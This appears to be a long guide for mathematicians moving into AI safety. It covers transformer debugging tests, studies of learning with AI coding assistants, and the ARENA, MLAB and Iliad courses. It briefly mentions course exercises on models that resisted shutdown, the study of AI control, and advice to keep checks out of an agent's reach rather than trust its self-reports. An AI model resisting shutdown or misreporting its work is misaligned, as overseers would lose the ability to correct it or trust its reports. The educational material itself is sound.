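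The next check is to overfit one small batch. The learner runs the training loop on just, say, four sequences of 32 tokens until the model has memorised them. TU Berlin's *Common Debugging Patterns* gives code that does this for 1,000 steps, and comments that the loss should reach about 0 and that there is a bug if it doesn't. A failure usually means that the gradient isn't reaching some parameters, the learning rate is badly off, or the loss doesn't suit the task.

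For a causal language model, though, the loss can't always reach 0. If two of the four sequences start with the same token and continue differently, the best possible prediction after that token gives each continuation probability 1/2, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on each. This adds only about 0.01 to the average over all 124 predictions in the batch, so it is easy to miss. A learner can include such a pair on purpose and check the loss on the second token alone. If it falls well below 0.69, the model has access to tokens that it shouldn't.

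A more direct test for that is to change the last token and check that no earlier output moves:

```python
model.eval()
changed = tokens.clone()
changed[:, -1] = (changed[:, -1] + 1) % 50257
before, after = model(tokens), model(changed)
torch.testing.assert_close(before[:, :-1], after[:, :-1])
```

None of these tests is enough alone, as a few typical mistakes show. "One batch" here means an ordinary batch, without the planted pair.

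| Mistake | Row sums | Starting loss | One batch | Changed last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over queries | caught | missed | usually missed | caught |
| No causal mask | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Initial output weights too large | missed | caught | usually missed | missed |
| Optimizer never changes the parameters | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| Target is the current token, not the next one | missed | usually missed | missed | missed |

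Nothing in the table reliably catches the last mistake, in which the model only has to copy the token it was just given. The way to find it is to print a few inputs and targets as text and read them. A loss near 0 on unseen text is another sign, because English isn't that predictable.

### What agents can do unaided

A current coding agent would rarely take the softmax over the wrong axis in a standard transformer, because it was trained on many correct implementations. Errors are more likely in code that nobody has written before, which includes a lot of research code.

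The best recent numbers come from inside OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

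A more important figure for alignment researchers is OpenAI's success rate for building the environments in which models are trained and evaluated, because much of empirical alignment research consists of building such environments. That rate was only 29%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

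Some of the improvement since March may have come from researchers changing which tasks they give the agents, as OpenAI warns. Its staff also know which jobs suit an agent, and the median researcher there uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so a newcomer will probably get worse results from agents. Still, the demand for junior human help looks weak. In an internal poll described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

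Failures are often hard to see, which makes them harder to manage. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* describes eight projects in which researchers, mostly biologists, had agents repair or rewrite scientific software. In one, an agent rewrote a statistics package called bayesm. The new version ran 2 to 20 times faster, but in one method the agent had used the reciprocal of a key parameter, and there was a separate error in the calculation. Tests of agreement had missed a bug that showed up only when the researchers ran the code on thousands of synthetic data sets with known answers. These accounts show that an output can look plausible to experts and still be wrong, but OpenAI and the researchers wrote them themselves, after the fact, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

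### What people learn when an AI writes the code

Someone has to design tests like that one, and this skill is hard to learn without having written and broken some code. Several experiments have measured how much people learn when an AI writes the code.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with the library. Half could use a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes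 sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for people who had it, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without it learned by fixing those errors. Some of the errors, such as passing Trio the result of calling a function instead of the function itself, involved ideas the quiz tested.

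Participants used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted them into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
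| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug and check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny (the 86% comes from two people) and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking questions caused the higher scores. Encouragingly, the seven who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the score.

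Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, because agents require even less effort from the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming*, giving 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their games without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, and that advantage reversed once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

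Reviewing the agent's changes seemed to help a bit. The seven students who approved changes file by file scored 78% on comprehension, and the six who accepted them automatically scored 62%. But the groups were small, the students who reviewed changes already knew more, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average.

The loss also seems to last at least two days. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, set three beginners' programming tasks in C and analysed results from 55 students. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, against 69% for those with ordinary web search. Two days later, the ChatGPT group scored 39% on questions about the work, against 52% for the web-search group.

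At least one experiment found a different result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored higher on a test taken without it, by 0.28 standard deviations the same day and 0.21 a week later. The advantage lasted for students who used AI mainly to explain things but faded for those who had it write the essay.

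Prose and code may be different, but the instructions probably matter too. Contractor and Reyes told students that the goal was to learn the topic, and performance affected their pay. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could, for a flat fee, and Balepur and colleagues didn't mention that questions would follow. So the coding experiments mostly show what happens when people are trying to get a job done, as most people are when they use an agent at work. A learner who treats the AI as a tutor may do much better.

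All four experiments ended within about a week, and none involved neural networks or mathematicians. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) avoids claiming that AI is eroding learning at scale, since nobody has measured it. Most of the experiments also tested a different skill from the one a mathematician needs. Forgetting the name of a Trio function does no harm if an agent can supply it, but losing practice at debugging is much worse for someone who will spend years checking what agents produce.

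### What to write, what to delegate and what to check

A reasonable rule is to write code by hand once if a mistake in it could change an experiment's conclusion without raising an error. This covers the five steps in the study sequence and, later, the loss, the measurement and the split of data between fitting and testing. During this stage, an AI is useful for explaining an error message or the difference between two functions, but it should not fix the error until the learner has tried for a while and has a guess about the cause. After this stage, an agent can write nearly everything, provided the learner keeps the checks.

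The probe for false answers described earlier, a small classifier fitted to a model's activations, gives an idea of how this works in practice.

| Part of the project | Who writes it | Check that the researcher keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | Agent | Loss on ordinary text is far below 10.8 |
| Saving activations at the last token | Researcher the first time, then agent | Print the token at the saved position for 20 answers |
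| Dividing the questions into two sets | Researcher | No question appears in both |
| Fitting the probe | Researcher the first time, then agent | With shuffled labels, accuracy on held-out answers is about 50% |
| Making it run faster | Agent | Fast and slow versions agree on ten inputs |
| Plots | Agent | Recompute one plotted number from the raw data |

The researcher should write down the expected result of each check before the agent starts and keep the checks where the agent can't edit them. Philip Ewels, who led one of the projects in The Decoder's article, never let the models judge their own accuracy and built a separate set of tests. The researcher also shouldn't accept an agent's closing message that everything matches as evidence. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) makes this point about agents reproducing published results, and its procedure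 relies instead on saved records and on checks that a result must pass before it counts as a match.

Checks can't settle every question, because correct code sometimes runs a different experiment from the one the researcher had in mind. Suppose she wants an ablation, which means disabling part of a system to see what changes, and asks an agent to stop the second token in the attention example from attending to the first. The agent could set that score to −∞ before the softmax, which shifts the missing attention onto the second token, changing the weights from (1/4, 3/4) to (0, 1) and the output to 6. Or it could set the weight to 0 after the softmax, which removes that attention entirely, leaving weights of (0, 3/4) and an output of 4.5. Both are legitimate experiments and both run without errors, but the second fails the row-sum test, which would at least prompt her to ask which one she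 wanted.

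## Engineering bootcamps: MLAB and ARENA

A bootcamp is a full-time course of a few weeks built around programming exercises. It covers much of the same material as the study sequence above, but students work in pairs, with an instructor nearby who has probably seen their bugs before. The main one in AI safety is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs in London about three times a year. It turned down roughly 15 of every 16 applicants to its summer 2026 course, but it publishes its exercises for anyone to use.

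### Where the exercises came from

In January 2022, Redwood Research, an alignment research group in Berkeley, and the non-profit Lightcone ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). It had 28 participants, and Redwood planned a second run for about 40 that August. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, in addition to lectures and reading. They wrote small pieces of machine-learning code from a fixed curriculum. Buck Shlegeris, one of the organisers, thought people learned faster this way than by reading papers or trying to reproduce them in full, because they found out sooner whether they had understood something.

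MLAB sought strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied maths. They had to know eigenvectors and basic vector calculus, and be able to learn Jacobians and tensor diagrams (drawings of sums over indices) quickly. Most mathematicians would have found the programming requirement harder to meet than the maths requirement. Shlegeris nevertheless recommended the course to people planning to do theoretical alignment research, and Redwood Research confirmed this when a reader asked what he meant.

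The bootcamp also helped Redwood recruit. About two-thirds of the first participants were students who couldn't start a job straight away, leaving about nine who could. Redwood offered jobs to four participants, three of whom accepted, and hired three of the teaching assistants.

In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall name MLAB and Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum as the main sources of ARENA's curriculum. Redwood hadn't published the MLAB material when it announced the second run. Hilton's curriculum was public, but it consisted of papers and exercises for people who already knew the basics, most of whom would have struggled without a mentor.

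A report on ARENA's second run, which lasted six weeks in mid-2023, describes a four-day chapter on training large models across many GPUs. Participants gave the chapter's structure a median rating of 5 out of 10 and said that ready-made libraries had hidden the details they needed to understand. The organisers dropped the chapter and moved its most important parts elsewhere, so people who finish ARENA today still have a lot to learn about running large experiments.

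### A day at ARENA

A day at ARENA begins at 10 with a lecture and ends at 6, with lunch at noon and a break at 3:30. That leaves about six hours of work, according to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a critique by a former participant and teaching assistant who now manages research at MATS, a mentored research programme. After the lecture, participants work in pairs through a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with code and leaves some functions blank. They fill in a function, run the tests that come with it, and move on if the tests pass.

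Pairs who get stuck can call over a teaching assistant through Slack. Everyone fills in a two-minute form at the end of the day, and ARENA feeds the answers about pair programming into an algorithm that tries to match people who work well together. Pair programming still divided participants more than anything else in summer 2026. Many thought it was the most valuable part of the course, but beginners can have a hard time. In *Deco's Quick takes*, Deco, a software engineer who had built apps in Swift, recalls often being the weaker partner at a similar bootcamp in Oxford and struggling to remember basic PyTorch syntax. A mathematician with little coding experience can expect similar difficulty, though probably less with the linear algebra.

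### What participants build

The first week is optional and covers the basics of PyTorch, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter across an image), optimisation and backpropagation. Participants write convolutions themselves before using PyTorch's versions. Twenty-five people took the week in summer 2026, and two skipped it.

The second week covers transformers and interpretability. Participants build GPT-2, then investigate how it works. An early exercise concerns induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. They let a model continue a passage that appeared earlier in its input.

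The usual test for induction heads uses a sequence of n tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and written out twice. On the first half, no model can average a loss below 10.82, the loss for uniform guessing, because the tokens are random. On the second half, a model that copies can get close to 0. The heads responsible can be found by measuring the attention from each position i in the second half to position i − n + 1. In the sequence "cat seven blue cat seven blue", for example, the fourth position should attend to the second, because "seven" followed "cat" the first time. A head that puts nearly all its attention on these positions is an induction head.

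A longer exercise replicates a paper on how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Participants run the model on a version of the sentence with different names, copy one attention head's output from that run into the original run, and measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" falls. A large fall means the head is important for predicting "Mary".

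Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, added eight sets of exercises in early 2026, each meant to take one or two days. *New ARENA material*, the post announcing them, describes a set on linear probes that reproduces two published results, including one on how models represent true and false statements. This set uses the same method as the false-answer project described earlier. In another set, learners examine cases in which a model resisted shutdown and work out whether it was misaligned or just confused. In a third, they look for the mechanism behind a failed experiment. These exercises are closer to the daily work of empirical alignment research than building GPT-2 is.

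The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, where each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ < 1. Then

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next action a′. This is the Bellman equation. With finitely many states and actions, the right-hand side is a contraction in the sup norm, so repeatedly applying it to any starting guess converges to Q. With one state, one action, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the answer is 10, and the guesses run 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, with the error shrinking by a tenth each time.

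Participants in summer 2026 built a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of values with a neural network trained to make the two sides of the equation agree. The contraction argument no longer applies, and training can diverge. Mathematicians may find this week surprisingly difficult because they have to debug a program that doesn't satisfy the hypotheses of the theorem they know.

Later in the week, participants train language models with human feedback and with rewards that a program can check. The outline for ARENA's autumn 2026 run no longer lists deep Q-learning but includes LoRA, a way to fine-tune large models with less compute. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a low-rank matrix AB to add to it. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 update has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many.

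The fourth week covers evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Participants write a multiple-choice benchmark, use a language model to generate more questions for it, and run it with Inspect, a library from UK AISI. They also build agents and can study AI control, methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

Each participant spends the last week reproducing a paper or doing their own small project. One project from ARENA 2.0 trained probes on a larger version of GPT-2 to look for directions that represent truth. Another looked for the part of a maze-solving network that made it pursue the wrong goal. O'Rourke and McDougall report that several participants kept working on their projects long after the course ended.

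### Results in summer 2026

ARENA 8.0 ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 and drew 571 applications, the most so far. ARENA gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure fits better with the attendance numbers, since 8 of the 35 couldn't attend and 27 people started. One person left partway through. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had doctorates or were working towards one, and only four had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers.

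Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before the course and on its last day. The table compares the averages with those ARENA reported for the previous three runs, 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0.

| | 5.0 (spring 2025) | 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 7.0 (winter 2026) | 8.0 (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 350 | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants surveyed | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
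| With or pursuing a doctorate | 11 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| PyTorch | 5.0 → 7.4 | 5.1 → 7.1 | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Weeks of self-study for the same result | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Found the course too short | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

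Applications doubled between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, while the number of places stayed at about 30. The ratings changed much less from one iteration to the next. PyTorch ratings rose by 2.0 to 2.7 points each time, and the most academic group started lowest and gained the most, which is mildly encouraging for mathematicians.

The estimate of 9.6 weeks is the sum of participants' separate guesses for the four taught weeks. It leaves out the final project, so it should be compared with four weeks rather than five. Participants therefore thought that a week at ARENA was worth about 2.4 weeks of studying alone. The ratio was 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations, so someone who can get help with only one part of the material should probably get it with reinforcement learning.

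The guess for the interpretability week has fallen from 3.5 weeks in autumn 2025 to 3.2 and then 2.4. The guess for reinforcement learning hasn't fallen, as it should have if better AI tutors had made self-study easier. The interpretability week may instead now contain more material than people can finish, so they learn less and would need less time to learn it on their own.

### What the ratings can't show

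All of these skill figures are self-assessments, and people's idea of a 5 changes as they learn. For example, a topologist might rate her PyTorch skills a 5 before the course, realise during it that she was a 3, and rate herself a 6 at the end. The survey would record a gain of one point, although she gained three on her new scale. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 pointed out this problem. The bias can also make improvement look too large, if people underestimate themselves at first. In ARENA 8.0, most people thought their first rating had been about right, but a sizeable minority had underestimated themselves and two had overestimated themselves.

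Participants may also answer generously because they fill in the survey on the last day of a course they enjoyed (they gave it 8.8 out of 10). In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to add measures other than self-report, such as standard criteria for judging the final projects. Three years later, the impact reports still rely mostly on surveys. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so giving participants a similar one at the end would be an easy improvement.

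There is also no comparison group. A strong applicant who spent the same five weeks at home with the free exercises and a coding agent would have learned something too, and nobody has measured how much. James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, wrote in a reply to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that the team had looked at applicants close to the cut-off and found that attending affected what they did later. That would be the best evidence available, but ARENA hasn't published it, and Hindmarch conceded that the effect might come from having ARENA on a CV rather than from anything learned there. A lottery among borderline applicants would give a cleaner comparison, but collecting enough people would take several cohorts.

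The job figures are even weaker evidence of the course's effect. Six participants finished ARENA 8.0 with confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had their offers before it started. Another six were applying for particular jobs, and two of those applications came about through attending ARENA. Most of the eight people with confirmed work after ARENA 5.0 had also arranged it beforehand. Some came to prepare for a job they already had, which is a sensible reason to attend.

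ARENA doesn't split its results by discipline, so it is unknown whether mathematicians gain more or less from the course than engineers. It named pure mathematics among participants' fields in spring 2025, and epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics for summer 2026. Lovkush Agarwal, who has a PhD in pure mathematics, took the course and later taught at ARENA. But he had already worked as a data scientist from 2021 to 2024, according to his MATS biography, so his experience is weak evidence for how someone coming straight from a mathematics department would do.

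### Pace, and what the exercises leave out

About ten of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, though about as many praised them. Several found the interpretability week too intense, and some reported that they and others had got through only about half of the intended material. The six who thought the course was too short mainly wanted time to review and to catch up when they fell behind.

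This is partly deliberate. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* says that many notebooks contain far more than a day's work, and that ARENA advises people to skip exercises or look at solutions. The proposal's author got through two of the five large interpretability notebooks as a participant, but as a teaching assistant he could still help others with the rest after skimming the beginning of each. Mathematicians used to checking every line of a proof may find it uncomfortable to leave a notebook half finished, but they should do so anyway. Shlegeris gave similar advice about MLAB, where he would rather participants understood part of the material well than finished all of it.

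The critique's main objection is to the kind of skill the exercises teach. ARENA exercises have right answers and come with tests, whereas a researcher has to decide what to measure, choose training settings, clean the data and judge whether a bad result is due to the idea or the code. ARENA spends little time on any of this. Some participants also wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including baselines and statistical significance. Working with coding agents was among the most frequent requests for new material.

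The author proposes making the existing notebooks an entry requirement and spending the four weeks on one-week research projects. Hindmarch expected this to teach people more if they had done the notebooks properly first, but thought few would manage that on their own. Another commenter said a week is very little time to relearn a topic and do research on it. Someone who had done both ARENA and MATS agreed with the author. They thought the most valuable material would fit into a week, and said solving the exercises hadn't noticeably improved their research. They most valued the confidence, the friendships and the validation of getting in.

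The critique also argues that ARENA works mainly as a signal. It cites at least four people who took ARBOx, a two-week version of the course, and went on to competitive fellowships, which the author thinks they would probably have got anyway. Hindmarch read the same fact as a sign that a structured course makes people better applicants. The data fit both readings. The difference matters to funders, who want more good researchers, but it matters less to applicants, who benefit either way. A mathematician with no engineering on their CV may gain more from the signal than most applicants.

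The objection about skills is weaker for people who can't yet write a training loop, since they couldn't do much research in a week anyway. A mathematician in that position can treat ARENA as a course in writing research code and learn experiment design separately.

### Applying

ARENA selects for technical ability, especially in Python, and for the likelihood that someone will work on safety rather than on AI in general. Applicants fill in a form, which should take no more than 90 minutes, then complete a coding test and an online interview. The form asks for evidence that they have engaged with AI safety research. Hindmarch, who posts as JamesH, said that he isn't looking for perfect answers and that regular readers of the main AI safety forums shouldn't need hours of research.

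The coding test is the step most likely to catch a mathematician out. ARENA described the one for its winter 2026 run as Leetcode-style, after a website of short algorithm puzzles. These puzzles have little to do with neural networks, and nothing in the study sequence above prepares anyone for them. A typical one, which is not from ARENA's test, asks whether a list contains two entries that add up to a given target. The obvious solution checks every pair, which means about 5 billion checks for a list of 100,000 numbers. A faster one goes through the list once and remembers what it has seen:

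```python
def has_pair(nums, target):
    seen = set()
    for x in nums:
        if target - x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
    return False
```

The check has to come before `seen.add(x)`. Otherwise, the function would return `True` for the list [3] and the target 6, because it would count the 3 twice. Someone who can write code like this without help, and who thinks of testing a list with one entry, is on the right track. A few weeks of regular practice would be sensible for anyone who can't.

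It also helps to have built a transformer already. Before the course, ARENA 8.0 participants rated their confidence in building a simple one at 6.6 out of 10, so most had seen the idea before. Successful applicants to ARENA's autumn 2026 run had about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises.

The course pays for travel, visas, housing and food but not a stipend, so people without a salary or a grant have to cover five weeks of rent at home. The process is also slow. Applications for ARENA 8.0 opened on 24 February, decisions came on 15 April and the course began on 25 May.

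### Using the exercises alone

Most people who want to take ARENA will have to do it at home. The exercises are free on ARENA's website, which also has a study planner and a chatbot that answers questions about a chosen section. ARENA publishes other resources for independent learners, and there is a Slack group for them.

Working through all the material alone is usually a mistake. It takes about 290 hours (9.6 weeks at 30 hours a week), so someone with ten hours a week would need more than six months. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, by a graduate of the course, warns that people working alone are likely to be slower, and that it is hard to concentrate for six or seven hours a day without a partner. One participant in ARENA 8.0 thought the main benefit of attending was structure and motivation, not speed. Meeting at a fixed time with a friend who is also learning can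 provide some of both.

ARENA used to tell people to do the exercises without a coding assistant, but McDougall now leans towards using language models to move through the material faster and completing only the exercises that seem worthwhile. This goes a little too far for a beginner, because people who let an AI write their code learned less in the experiments described earlier. The plan below is a compromise for a mathematician with ten hours a week for ten weeks. Its hours are rough guesses and allow more time than a pair would need in London.

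| Material | Hours | What to write without AI |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and the training loop | 16 | Everything |
| Building a transformer | 15 | Everything |
| Induction heads | 12 | The test that finds them |
| Linear probes | 12 | The data split and the accuracy measure |
| One set on alignment science | 15 | A prediction of each result before running it |
| A small project | 30 | The design and the write-up |

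The transformer exercises have to come early because all of McDougall's new sets assume them. The rest can be done in fairly flexible order. Reinforcement learning is left out because it takes the longest to learn alone, and a learner can add it when a project requires it.

### Shorter and part-time courses

ARBOx, in Oxford, consists of a week of preparation and two weeks in person. One recent run spent its first week on convolutional networks, transformers and interpretability, then two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project. Of the 19 participants who answered a survey about that run, 14 were happy with its length and five wanted more time. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* recommends ARBOx over ARENA because it delivers much of the value in 40% of the time. That is a good reason for a lecturer who is free only between terms to choose ARBOx. Someone with five free weeks would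 probably learn more at ARENA, as one of ARBOx's organisers acknowledged.

ML4Good's bootcamps usually last little more than a week and have used parts of ARENA's material. They suit people who want to find out whether they like this work before committing a month to it.

People who can't leave their jobs could look for something like TARA, a 14-week course in the Asia-Pacific region based on ARENA's curriculum. According to *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, participants meet in their home city on Saturdays, study on their own during the week and finish with a project. The Iliad Intensive is a course for mathematicians who would rather begin with theory.

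## Courses designed for mathematicians: the Iliad programmes

The Iliad Intensive is a full-time, four-week introduction to AI alignment for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It began in London in April 2026 and mainly teaches theory, whereas ARENA mainly teaches people to write research code. Iliad, which organises the Intensive, is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. It also runs a conference series and is setting up a journal.

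### Four weeks, with about one day of engineering

Students work from 10 to 6, five days a week, which leaves about 6.5 hours of learning a day after breaks, or about 130 hours in all. Iliad planned 20 one-day modules for April, in five clusters: alignment, learning, interpretability, agency, and safety guarantees and their limits. On the debate day, for example, students prove that a judge with limited time who listens to two debaters with unlimited computing power can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

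Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released the curriculum on 11 May in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, partly for self-study. It has 19 taught modules, a list of prerequisites, lecture notes, exercises with solutions and some coding problems. The two days listed as "Deep Learning" in the April timetable cover theory.

| Module | Subject | What students program |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of Learning | What any learning system must overcome, in theory | Nothing listed |
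| Mysteries of Deep Learning | Why large networks generalise when they could just memorise | Nothing listed |
| Intro to ML Engineering | PyTorch, renting GPUs, tracking experiments, how developers train language models | A small network and an attention step |
| Mechanistic Interpretability | Methods, main findings and critiques | Short exercises, including one on induction heads |
| Reinforcement Learning | Learning from rewards, with finitely many states | Small grid worlds, for those who choose the coding stream |

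Only the engineering day is mostly about programming. Even a student who chooses the coding stream in reinforcement learning has just three days, or about 20 hours, in which code plays a large part, and some of that time goes to lectures and reading. The morning of the engineering day runs from tensors to transformers, with separate tracks for beginners and experienced students, while ARENA spends more than a week on similar material. Someone who arrives without having written a training loop will probably have seen one by the end, but may not be able to write one from scratch.

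### The reinforcement learning day

In April, students could spend the practical part of this day on ARENA's introductory exercises or on the theory stream's sheet of proofs. The tasks on the sheet are to solve the Bellman equation analytically, then to prove that two algorithms, policy iteration and Q-learning, converge.

In state A, a program can stay, for a reward of 1, or go to state B, for a reward of 0. In B it can only stay, for a reward of 2 each time. The discount γ is again 0.9 per step. Suppose the program tosses a fair coin whenever it is in A. Let V be the vector of expected total rewards from A and B, r the vector of expected immediate rewards and P the matrix of transition probabilities. Then

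V = r + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

The inverse exists because the rows of P sum to 1, so γP has sup norm γ < 1. Here r = (0.5, 2) and P has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), so V ≈ (17.27, 20).

Policy iteration uses V to choose a better rule for acting. Staying in A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 17.27 ≈ 16.5, and going is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the new rule is always to go. The value of A rises to 18. Staying is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is still less than 18, so the algorithm stops.

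To prove that this works in general, let T′ be the map V ↦ r′ + γP′V for the new rule. The new rule picks the best action given V, so T′V ≥ V in every state. Since T′ preserves inequalities, V ≤ T′V ≤ T′T′V ≤ …, and this sequence converges to the new rule's value, so no state gets worse. There are finitely many deterministic rules, so the algorithm must stop, and it can only stop at a solution of the Bellman equation for the best possible rule. The new value is also at least T′V, the result of one step of the Bellman contraction, so each round multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most γ.

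Most mathematicians would find that routine. Q-learning is harder, because the program doesn't know r or P and has to learn from samples. Döring, Schmidt and Wille (2026), in *9. Exercise Sheet*, set a comparable problem for a university course in Mannheim. They write the update as

Qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ + αₙ(F(Qₙ) − Qₙ + εₙ),

where F(Q) is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, αₙ is a step size and εₙ is the gap between the sampled value and its expectation. Students have to show that Qₙ converges almost surely to the true values. The usual conditions are that the program keeps trying every action in every state, that the step sizes have an infinite sum, so the estimate can move as far as it needs to, and that their squares have a finite sum, so the noise averages out. With one state, one action, γ = 0 and αₙ = 1/n, Qₙ is the average of the rewards so far, and the theorem reduces to the strong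 law of large numbers.

Programmers often use a constant step size instead, which breaks the last condition. In the one-action case with αₙ = 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating indefinitely, with a standard deviation about 23% as large as a single reward's. A student in the coding stream might see this on a plot and not know whether it was a bug. The theory stream would teach the reason, but its students might never plot the estimate.

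Doing both would be worthwhile, since the values worked out by hand can be used to test the code. With regular restarts in A, a correct Q-learning program should give staying there a value of 17.2. SARSA, a similar algorithm in the coding stream, uses the action the program takes next instead of the best one, so it should give 16.5 if the program keeps tossing its coin. If a program meant to run Q-learning returns 16.5, it probably contains the wrong update rule.

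### Results so far

Iliad has published its curriculum but not the outcome data needed to judge the course. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published survey figures, test results or participants' later jobs for any cohort. It reports, without giving numbers, that April's participants liked the course overall and recommended it, but that the teaching was not consistently as good as the organisers wanted and the choice of topics did not convince everyone. ARENA's figures have serious weaknesses, but they allow comparisons between cohorts.

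A mathematician can judge the materials directly, though, and should read them critically. A commenter on the release objected to a passage about coherence arguments, which try to derive rational preferences from the fact that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be led into a loss. The passage claimed that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function. This is false unless we assume the agent can compare every pair of options.

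Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A⁻, and has no preference between B and either of them. It could swap A for B and then B for A⁻, and end up worse off. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. But no utility function represents its preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A⁻. Another commenter accepted the objection but said that many real tasks, such as making a profit, have a measure of success that ranks every outcome. This kind of argument is good practice for students who plan to do theory, who are more likely to notice when a theorem lacks a hypothesis than when an experiment lacks a baseline.

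### Getting a place

The April course accepted 16 of 40 applicants, so it was far easier to get into than ARENA. Iliad told one person that they would probably have got in with two calculus courses, one probability course, and self-taught linear algebra and real analysis. It expected later rounds to be harder to get into. Cohorts had grown to around 35 people by the autumn, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

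Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) says that Iliad selected people for courses from August onwards by "estimated mathematical strength". The August course compressed the material into three weeks in Berkeley, and four-week courses followed in London in September, Berkeley in October and London in November. Each came with $5,000 for travel and housing. Unlike ARENA, Iliad doesn't mention a coding test.

### The Fellowship and the residency before it

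Strong performance in the Intensive can lead to a place on the Iliad Fellowship, about three months of mentored research. Both programmes grew out of a six-week pilot residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt) in London in January and February 2026. The residency was mainly for doctoral students and postdocs. PIBBSS offered $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority, and a list of more than 30 possible projects, including one on Morse theory and gradient flow and another on the polyhedral geometry of ReLU networks.

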